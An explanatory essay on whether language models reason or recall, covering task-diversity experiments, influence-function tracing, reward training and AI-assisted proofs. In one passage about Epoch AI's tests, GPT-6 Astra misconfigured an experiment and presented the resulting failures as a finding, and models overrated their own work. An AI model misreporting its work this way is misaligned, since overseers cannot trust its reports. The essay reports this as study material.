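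To find out which parts of the network were failing, Behnia and colleagues transplanted parts from a model trained on nine contexts per fact into models trained on just one context per fact. A token first passes through the embedding, which converts it into a list of numbers. Attention layers then determine how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction. Finally, the unembedding converts the result into a probability for every possible next token.

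Transplanting either the embedding or the attention patterns corrected the placement of facts and most errors in the filler, but recall improved only when the unembedding was transplanted with one of them. The unembedding also caused the slow start in broad training. Models that started with a good one learned facts at about the same pace regardless of the number of contexts. The networks were therefore large enough to represent the general solution, but training on narrow text did not lead them to it.

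These networks had only four layers, the filler used three different tokens, and the task was recall. Naming Mira's city in any kind of document doesn't require reasoning, although a model that can do it has a fact available for reasoning that a narrowly trained model would miss. The networks also learned the filler patterns more slowly when the number of facts increased from 10 to 100.

### How many tasks it takes to learn a method

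An earlier experiment varied the number of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Each prompt contained up to 16 input-output pairs that followed a hidden rule with some random noise, and the model had to predict the next output. If each input were a single number, the rule y = 2x would be one task and y = 5x another, but the actual inputs had eight numbers each.

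Suppose a model has trained only on those two rules, and its prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6), followed by the input 4. If the model has memorised its tasks, it will use the rule that fits better, y = 2x, and predict 8. If it has learned regression, a general method for fitting a line, it will estimate the slope from the pairs. At the experiment's noise level, the best estimate is 2.86, which gives a prediction of 11.4. The pairs fit y = 3x exactly, which would give 12, but the method allows for noise by shrinking slopes towards zero.

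Raventós and colleagues calculated both predictions for every prompt and checked which one the model's answer resembled. They kept the total at 128 million prompts and varied the number of distinct tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the model behaved as if it had memorised them. With more tasks, it moved towards regression, a general method that also works on tasks the model has never seen. The effect of adding more prompts per task depended on how many tasks there were. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, extra prompts made the model rely more on the tasks it had memorised, while above the threshold they brought it closer to regression. Networks with more layers had a higher threshold, perhaps because they could memorise more tasks.

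Later work has found the same shift in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it as very robust across several kinds of task. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that it persists when the training tasks have more structure and that it does not depend on the choice of test tasks.

The tasks also need to differ enough from one another. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) represented each rule as a direction in ten-dimensional space and trained models only on directions within a certain angle of a fixed one. When that angle was below about 120°, the models did well only on directions like those in training. Above it, they did well on every direction, including some more than 50° away from any they had trained on. This result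 is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of the fixed one.

Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 models, varying the number of tasks and their spread together. Models trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on many similar tasks could solve new tasks of the same kind, and those trained on many varied tasks could also solve tasks outside the training range.

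Networks can learn a general method from varied data and then lose it with further training. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small networks on sequences from random processes in which each symbol depends on the one before. Networks trained on few processes memorised them, while those trained on enough processes learned to estimate the rules of any process from the prompt. With an intermediate number, the networks first learned the general method and then lost it, because memorising the training processes lowered the loss further. The more processes the training data contained, the longer the general method lasted. Gibson and colleagues infer that above a second threshold in the number of processes it would last indefinitely, because the network could no longer memorise any of them reliably.

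In all these experiments, a "task" is one setting of a formula, and every task in an experiment has the same form. The experiments show how variety can make a network switch from memorising cases to using a method, but they don't show how many subjects or books a language model needs, or whether practice with one method helps with another.

### Methods without facts

If reasoning depends more on methods than on facts, text that demonstrates a procedure but states no facts should still help. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Procedural Pretraining* by first training models on sequences generated by simple programs that, for example, sorted numbers, removed duplicates or balanced brackets.

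Each kind of sequence helped with different skills. Small networks that had trained on nested brackets retrieved the right item from a long list 98% of the time, compared with 10% for networks without that training. Training on rows of ones and zeros that changed step by step according to a fixed rule helped most with one kind of addition. Shuffling the tokens removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the sequences' structure.

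Preparing models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with bracket sequences, equal to 0.1% to 0.3% of the ordinary training text, also improved their predictions of web text, code and mathematics. A model prepared this way reached the same loss with only 55% as much web text, 67% as much code or 86% as much mathematical text. Bracket sequences cover no subject, so breadth of knowledge cannot explain these gains.

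Better prediction of web text is only indirect evidence about reasoning. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It found that brief early training on an abstract memory task made small language models better at questions that require several linked steps. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) compared facts with procedures, but supplied them while the model was answering rather than in its training text. Models trained to reason at length gained more from guidance on procedure than from facts. Ordinary retrieved documents often gave them little help or made their answers worse.

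### Tracing an answer to documents

The experiments so far used artificial text. To study real training text, researchers can estimate which documents contributed to a particular answer. Removing one document, retraining the model and comparing the answers would measure this directly, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model:

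influence = g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document).

Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that text would change with each of the network's adjustable numbers. If the two gradients are similar, the adjustment that makes the document more likely also makes the answer more likely. In a network with two adjustable numbers, leaving out H, an answer with gradient (1, 2) and a document with gradient (2, 1) score 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. A document with gradient (2, −1) scores 0, so it has no estimated influence. H, the Hessian, corrects for the curvature of the loss, since an adjustment of the same size can matter more in one direction than in another. It is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

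Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They ranked a sample of 5 million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question asked for the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

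They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer to each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the slope questions, documents that showed the method often ranked highly. The slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) is (8 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 3, and a page that explains the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) also helps with other pairs of points. For all 20 slope questions, the 100 most influential documents for the larger model included at least one that gave the procedure in code or mathematics. A document that influenced one slope answer also tended to influence the others, while most factual answers shared few influential documents.

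Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were applying procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the result of at least one step, but in documents that had not reached the top 500. The most useful documents could have been in the rest of the pretraining text, which they did not rank, though they consider this unlikely for such simple sums. They also left out the influence of post-training. Some of the overlap between questions came from the way the solutions set out their steps.

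Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested in *Under the Influence* whether influence functions find the right documents. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, to identify facts that a model got right only when those sentences were in its training text. For each of these facts, they measured what share of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. The best method averaged 35%. When one method ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model, about two thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, where up to 86% of the top sentences contained the right pattern.

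Filtering out the sentences that stated a fact also often didn't prevent a model from learning it. The Wikipedia model knew roughly 660 of the facts that its text supported well. A model trained without the supporting sentences failed on 261 of those but could still answer the other 60%, from other clues or from sentences that the filter had missed.

These results weaken half of the argument by Ruis and colleagues. If influence functions miss many of the sentences behind a fact, they could also miss documents that contain the answer to an arithmetic problem. The other half, that pages about the slope formula repeatedly ranked highly for slope questions, is less affected because missed documents cannot explain it. The models in the newer study were also much smaller, and earlier work suggests that influential documents relate more abstractly to the answer in larger models.

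Tracing is even harder with real web text, which is full of redundant documents and distractors. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that both made tracing less accurate, using invented facts so that the researchers knew exactly which documents stated each one.

Training examples in one subject can also influence a model's answers in another. In *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), mathematics examples had the most influence on mathematics answers and programming examples had the most on programming answers, but each also contributed to the other. This is consistent with the large share of code that Ruis and colleagues found among the influential documents for their mathematics questions, but it is still an estimate from a finished model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) goes further by changing the data that its method identifies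 and checking whether particular circuits in the network still form. Even with accurate tracing, finding what to add to the next collection takes new training runs because, as *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) points out, the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to show it next.

### Adding varied reasoning text to pretraining

Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (*Front-Loading Reasoning*, 2025) trained four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on a trillion tokens. One model's training data was all general text. For the other three, a fifth of the tokens came from collections of questions with worked answers.

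The large collection had 336 billion tokens of uneven quality, 56% of them mathematics, 17% code and 27% science and general reasoning. The small one had 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long, detailed solutions, of which 71% were mathematics, 21% code and 8% science. The third model trained on a combination of the two. These are the percentage scores before any post-training.

| Worked answers in pretraining | Mathematics | Science | Code | General reasoning | Average |
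|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 47.1 | 40.9 | 75.6 | 52.7 |
| Small, high-quality | 52.6 | 46.9 | 44.3 | 76.1 | 55.0 |
| Large, diverse | 75.6 | 54.4 | 49.9 | 76.5 | 64.1 |
| Both | 72.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 | 64.1 |

Training on the large, diverse collection led to scores 9.1 points higher on average than training on the small one. Mathematics accounts for nearly two thirds of that lead, and science and code for almost all the rest. Scores on the general tests, which cover everyday situations and reading comprehension, hardly changed. The advantage was greatest in subjects that the added text covered heavily, so it falls short of the general improvement that the argument from wide reading predicts.

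Akter and colleagues attribute the lead to scale and diversity, but their experiment cannot separate the two. The large collection could supply 200 billion tokens, a fifth of a trillion, without repeating an example, while the small one must have repeated many times. If the small collection's examples averaged 10,000 tokens, the model would have seen each one about 17 times. Its lower score could come from this repetition, a narrower range of problems, or fewer methods to learn from. The collections also differed in subject and quality, and the large one may have contained more questions like those in the tests. Training on a random sample of the large collection, cut to the size of the small one, would have helped to separate the effect of size from the other differences.

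The model whose pretraining included the large collection kept its lead after post-training. Once all the models had trained on the small collection as example answers, it averaged 46.7% on a harder set of tests, compared with 37.3% for the model whose pretraining included the small collection. The model with no worked answers in its pretraining reached only 34.0%, even with twice as many example answers in post-training.

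Quality mattered more in the later training on example answers. The three models whose pretraining included worked answers averaged 45.0% after later training on the small collection and 31.5% after later training on the large one. The small collection's advantage was mostly in mathematics, science and code, while the large collection produced better scores for following instructions (54.6% against 43.6%).

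### When ten problems do as well as fifty

Another experiment varied the number of problems while keeping the number of worked solutions fixed, and found almost no benefit from breadth. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on 50 solutions written by a model that reasons at length about competition mathematics problems. They then tested it on 256 other competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

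| Training set | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 10 problems, 5 solutions each | 21.2% |
| 25 problems, 2 solutions each | 20.9% |
| 50 problems, 1 solution each | 19.3% |

For comparison, a mathematics model more than twice the size scored 11.7%. The narrowest set did slightly better, but a two-point difference on 256 problems could easily be chance.

A larger experiment had the same result. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared two sets of 64,000 sampled solutions, one with 128 solutions to each of 500 problems and the other with 4 solutions to each of 16,000. Training on only the correct solutions from each set produced nearly identical average scores.

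These findings are compatible with the large collection's better results in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, because the two kinds of experiment add data at different stages of training. A model in pretraining still has to learn the methods. Qwen2.5-32B had finished pretraining and probably knew most of the mathematics it needed, so 50 solutions could teach it to work at length, try several approaches and check its results. Ten problems may be enough to demonstrate that habit. The difference in quantity also supports this explanation, since 50 solutions of about 3,400 tokens each total 170,000 tokens, less than a millionth of the amount in the pretraining experiment's worked answers.

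Two more results from Du and colleagues support this explanation. Solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well (21.2%), which would be odd if the model were learning mathematics from them. The same training did not work on the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model, perhaps because they lacked the abilities that the examples bring out.

This explanation doesn't account for one result. Experienced problem solvers wrote out their own thinking on the same 50 problems, but training on their solutions gave scores of only 3.9% to 5.5%. These solutions should have helped if any demonstration of careful work were enough. Du and colleagues suspect that the mix of personal styles made the pattern harder to learn from so few examples. If so, one kind of variety hurt training at this stage.

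All the training and test problems in that experiment were also competition mathematics. A model may need examples from more subjects to reason about law and medicine as well, and comparing 10 mathematics problems with 50 cannot rule that out.

Varying the solutions to a single problem has had more effect than varying the problems. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers trained a model on critiques of 100 attempted solutions to one problem. The trained model averaged 42.2% on mathematics tests when ten models had written the attempts, compared with 38.7% or 37.6% when one model had written them all, depending on the model. The researchers attribute the higher score to the wider range of errors and reasoning patterns. However, they tested only two models as the sole source of attempts, and another might have done as well as the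 mixture.

Training on more varied solutions can also make a model's own solutions more varied. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) kept the training set at 300 examples and chose several dissimilar solutions to each problem. On hard problems, which the trained model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, its solutions differed more from one another than those of a model trained on one solution per problem. On problems it solved almost every time, they differed less. This pattern makes sense because having several approaches is most useful when the first one may fail, but it doesn't show whether the model can devise an approach that isn't in its training text.

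## Telling reasoning from recall

A test can show that a model reasons beyond its training text only if that text doesn't contain the answers. Published tests rarely guarantee this. Developers can remove exact copies of test questions from the training text, but paraphrases, translations and discussions of the questions often remain.

Researchers can detect some contamination by testing whether a model can complete a question from its opening words. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of the wording of questions from MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the questions word for word, but almost none of the problems that appeared after its release. But a model that can't complete a question may still have learned its solution, so researchers also use problems that are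 hard to solve from memory.

### Altering a known problem

Suppose a textbook contains this problem: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 50. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 6 × 12 − 50 = 22. Researchers can alter the problem in several ways, and a model's wrong answer to an altered version often shows how the model reached it.

| Version | Correct answer | Revealing mistake |
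|---|---|---|
| 7 trays of 13 rolls, 58 sold | 91 − 58 = 33 | 22, the published answer |
| The same, but 8 of the rolls are slightly smaller | 33 | 25, from subtracting the 8 |
| The same as the first version, but the baker then fills one more tray | 33 + 13 = 46 | 33, from following the original steps |

New numbers are the easiest change for a model to handle, because it may have memorised the pattern "trays times rolls, minus sales" and can fill in any numbers. With the small rolls and the extra tray, it also has to work out which facts matter and how.

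In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made such changes to GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Most models scored lower on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Adding an irrelevant remark, like the one about small rolls, cut scores by up to 65%. Even OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, lost about 17 percentage points.

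The researchers concluded that models were copying reasoning steps from their training data. This went further than their evidence, because the best models of the time lost very little accuracy when only the names and numbers changed. School problems also rarely include a number the solution doesn't need, so a model that subtracts the small rolls may have misinterpreted what the question's author wanted.

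Those results no longer apply to leading models. A model that can do research mathematics is unlikely to have much trouble with altered school problems, so these are now mainly useful for testing small models. Some small models are still easily confused. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) trained models with about half a billion and one billion parameters to find routes through a network of points. Rewording a puzzle without changing its meaning could change which route a model took.

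### Changing the rules

A memorised method still works when only the numbers change, but it gives the wrong answer when the rules change. For example, 27 + 35 is 62 in ordinary base-ten arithmetic. In base nine, the second column from the right counts nines instead of tens, so 7 + 5 makes one nine and three units, and the answer is 63. A model that answers 62 in base nine has used the base-ten rule.

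Wu, Qiu and colleagues built 11 tasks of this kind for *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They had GPT-4 and other models add in base nine, predict the output of programs in a version of Python that counts from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance, but much worse than under the normal rules. The researchers also used simple checks to test whether the models understood the new rules, so misreading the instructions can't explain all of the drop.

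They took this as a sign that the models had some general ability but relied heavily on procedures specific to familiar tasks. People also make more mistakes in base nine, because they have had less practice with it. A lower score therefore shows dependence on practice, and only a score near zero would suggest that a model had nothing but memorised answers.

ARC-AGI-3, a more recent test, consists of small original games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% for the company's 2026 model of that name. According to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, OpenAI used an adapter that carried the model's reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in its comparison had less favourable conditions. This makes the improvement over those models hard to measure, but it doesn't make the games more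 familiar to the model.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, calls the result a step change in interactive reasoning but cautions that it doesn't prove general intelligence. Developers can also train models on thousands of similar games. This would teach the models how to explore a new game, but not the rules of any game in the test.

### Problems newer than the training text

A problem written after a model's training ended can't be in the training text, though a similar one may be. Talkie's Python programs were an extreme case, because its training text was written before Python existed. The end of training is harder to date for modern models, since post-training may continue for months after pretraining. A model that can search the web may also find a solution during the test.

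Keeping problems private gives similar protection. The research group Epoch AI commissioned original problems from mathematicians for its FrontierMath test. Problems in the hardest group, Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks to solve. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model also solved the only problem in the tier that no earlier model had solved.

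OpenAI helped fund FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and solutions, but Epoch AI held some back. Contamination could therefore have raised Astra's score, but not by much. If Epoch AI had held back 40% of the problems and all of Astra's failures were among them, Astra would have failed 2.4 out of every 40 problems that OpenAI had never seen, and still scored 94% on them.

FrontierMath's remaining weakness is that it checks only the final answer, usually a number or a formula. A model can sometimes reach that answer by calculating a few simple cases and extending the pattern without proving that it holds. This takes mathematical skill and has little to do with recall, but a correct answer doesn't establish that every step was sound.

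### Problems that nobody had solved

A proof of an open problem avoids both weaknesses, because there is no solution to remember and every step has to be valid. In 2026, AI systems produced several such proofs, including two about the distribution of prime numbers.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Its inputs are complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below one trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of that number is wrong by at most about 1.1 million.

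The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, since it requires the real parts of the zeros to stay a fixed distance below 1 but not to equal 1/2. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved it and that human experts have since worked through the proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found while working with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical arguments. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the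 Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September.

Lean confirms that each step of a proof follows, but people still have to make sure that the code proves the right theorem. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how they did this within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separate programs, written in different languages, checked the resulting proof. The communities certified the proof as correct.

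Claude is very unlikely to have recalled this proof from its training text, because a correct proof would have earned its author a million-dollar prize and would probably have been noticed. The text did contain many wrong proofs, and Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that new ones appear every year. A model that only wrote the most likely continuation of "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis" would have produced another wrong proof.

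The proof may still recombine known methods. It builds on Mathlib, and by November the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was also public. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, which describes moving from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together. Human mathematicians often make discoveries this way, and choosing which methods to combine is a large part of the work. The proof has no readable version, so it is hard to tell how much of it is new. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

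Alpöge also guided the search, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is therefore conclusive evidence that a model and an expert together can reason their way to something new, and strong evidence that the model did a large share of the reasoning. It doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof alone. Whether producing such a proof requires understanding depends on what "understanding" means.

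### What training by reward adds to reading

The models behind these results learned from rewards as well as text. Predicting text teaches a model both correct answers and popular mistakes. When a program checks the model's answers to mathematics problems, a popular mistake earns no reward, and the model can learn from a solution that no person wrote.

The usual method is GRPO. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) gives the formula for how strongly it favours each attempt in a group:

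A = (R − mean) / standard deviation,

where R is the attempt's reward and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a value of 1.73, so training makes it more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training makes it less likely.

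If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing, so NVIDIA's researchers left out problems that the model always solved or always failed. This kind of reward can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. This raises the question of whether such training teaches a model new abilities or just makes it use existing ones more often.

### Solved at least once in k tries

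Researchers study this question with a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for a problem, they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 out of 10 attempts are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. The score on a test is the average over all its problems.

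Training can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 20% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. After training, it solves one problem in 90% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, but its pass@16 falls to 50%.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The models trained by reward did better than their base models with one attempt or a few, but with dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more of the problems. The base models could also solve almost everything the trained models could. Yue and colleagues argue that reward training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. By contrast, training on a stronger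 model's solutions did add solutions the model could not produce before.

With many attempts, however, a model can pass a problem under pass@k by luck. Answers in AIME, an American math competition that researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning, so luck could explain part of the base models' advantage but not all of the result.

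### Longer and more varied training

NVIDIA researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual and on more kinds of problems, about 136,000 in all, covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. GRPO often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and this penalty can eventually stop the model from learning. To keep training going, the researchers periodically replaced the starting model in this penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained.

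With one attempt per problem (pass@1), scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains are compatible with Yue and colleagues' argument because they are gains in pass@1. Some of the improvement on puzzles may also come from learning the required answer format.

A companion paper on the same model, *ProRL* (2025), compares the starting and trained models over many attempts at each problem. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model failed every time. On others, including some mathematics tests, the share of problems it solved at least once stayed the same or shrank. The successes are direct evidence against the view that training with rewards can only sharpen abilities a model already has. However, unlike an ordinary base model, the starting model had already trained on solutions from the much larger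 DeepSeek-R1, and the new abilities may depend on that earlier training.

The two sides are closer than they seem, because a very rare success and a new ability differ only in degree. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it will solve the long problem 35% of the time. Before this training, the model could sometimes do each step, but in practice it could not solve the long problem. Training that begins with short problems and continues for long enough can therefore produce abilities that look new on any realistic test.

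### How training loses solutions

Nguyen and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to "forks in the road", points where a solver has to choose a path before knowing which will work. A worked solution shows the path that succeeded, but usually not why the writer chose it.

In the route-finding puzzles, each starting point had two branches, and only one led to the target. One set of worked solutions went from start to target, which made the first step look like a guess. Another set solved the same puzzles backwards from the target, which left only one way to go at each step. Models trained on the backward solutions soon reached nearly perfect scores and kept them. Models trained on the forward solutions steadily improved at pass@1, but their pass@k for larger k rose and then fell. They had come to choose a branch with very high confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Training by reward had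 the same effect.

The researchers also trained models on school mathematics problems with solutions written in words or program code. Coverage eventually fell sharply when each problem came with only one kind of solution, but only slightly when each came with both. Both training sets had half their solutions in words and half in code, so the difference came from whether the model saw more than one way to solve the same problem. This is a more specific kind of variety than the breadth of a whole collection.

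Some of the lost solutions could be recovered without further training by making a model begin its attempts with different words, so that it tried different approaches. Training had made at least those solutions less likely without erasing them.

### Learning from eight problems

How much a model gains from rewards depends on its earlier training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Rahman, Shen and colleagues trained small models with GRPO on only eight problems. The table shows how many training steps passed before the reward leveled off, and how many percentage points the models had gained by then on MATH-500 and on a set of hard science questions.

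| Model | Eight problems in | Steps | MATH-500 | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | +29.7 | +10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | +32.1 | +7.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Mathematics | 55 | +10.8 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Science | 268 | +25.3 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Science | 161 | +32.3 | +6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Science | 61 | +7.3 | +1.8 |

Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on eight science problems improved its mathematics as much as training it on eight mathematics problems. Eight science problems can't have taught it that much mathematics, so the training must mostly have brought out what it had already learned. It may have memorised part of that, since another Qwen2.5 model could complete MATH-500 questions from their openings. Memorising MATH-500 questions can't explain the gains on the science questions, which were smaller.

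Llama reached the maximum reward sooner but gained less, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising the answers. Its solutions often didn't support its final answers. They were also more varied than Qwen's throughout, so varied attempts are of little use if the steps don't lead to the conclusion. When the researchers deliberately marked some wrong answers as correct, Llama learned to give those almost as readily as correct ones, and its test scores fell once at least half of the marks were wrong.

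They then trained a base version of Llama on written-out reasoning before training it with rewards. This let it learn from scarce or unreliable feedback, while training on final solutions to the same problems did not. Extra pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the written-out reasoning. These results are consistent with the benefit of putting worked answers into pretraining, and suggest that a model learns most from rewards when its earlier training text included reasoning that connects one step to the next.

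### Research without an answer key

Leading models do less well at work that a program can't check. Epoch AI gave several of them tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average in the October 2026 round. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones.

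GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that is particularly relevant to reasoning. In a small experiment on other models, it set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have asked whether the set-up could have caused them.

A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

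This evidence counts against the idea that success at mathematics will carry over to every kind of reasoning. It doesn't show that the models were reciting, because reusing an old idea can take a lot of thought, and most human research reuses ideas in this way. The models showed more telling weaknesses when they stopped at their first attempt and misjudged its quality. A proof checker would have rejected a bad first attempt and made them try again. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, with early evidence that models can't yet automate it. Epoch AI's summary of the study adds that a model will claim it can.

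These limits can change quickly. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 test in which leading models played the board game Earthborne Rangers 30 times without improving. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that two Gemini 4 models and Claude Fable 5.2 later became the first to improve substantially, over only 10 games.

### How much comes from breadth

A simplified example shows why neither reading nor checking is enough by itself. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a model's attempt at any one step is right 1% of the time. If a checker tests each step as the model writes it, the model will need about 100 attempts per step, or 10,000 in all. If the checker can test only the finished proof, the chance that a complete attempt succeeds is 1 in 10²⁰⁰, and no feasible amount of computing would be enough. But a program that had read nothing and typed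 random symbols would almost never get even one step right, so the checker would have almost nothing to accept.

Much of the 1% comes from the training text, which supplies definitions, methods and examples of one step following from another. Breadth matters to the extent that it includes the relevant methods. Although Qwen models were pretrained on at least 18 trillion tokens, they could not learn graph puzzles, which training text seldom covers, once half of the rewards were wrong. They could still learn mathematics and science from unreliable rewards. A wider range of text may also help a model connect distant fields, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may have required, but nobody has repeated that work with a model trained on a narrower range of text.

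The evidence that feedback, search and checking help is more direct, because researchers have varied the rewards and the number of attempts and measured the effect. How much these methods help depends on whether answers can be checked reliably. Lean can reject an invalid step in a proof, but no program can certify the right answer to a moral dilemma. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a model for winning arguments about such dilemmas, it learned to argue more firmly but its judgment did not improve, because they rewarded the argument without testing the verdict.

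## Deciding whether a capable model understands

A model that helps prove a famous theorem can clearly reason, but people still disagree about whether it understands what it proves. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) cite a survey of 480 researchers in natural language processing. 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language "in some non-trivial sense", and 49% disagreed.

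The survey left respondents to decide what understanding is, so two people who expected the same abilities from future models could still give opposite answers. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework for making the definition explicit. In it, whether a system understands a subject depends on which questions it has to answer and which answers and explanations the tester accepts.

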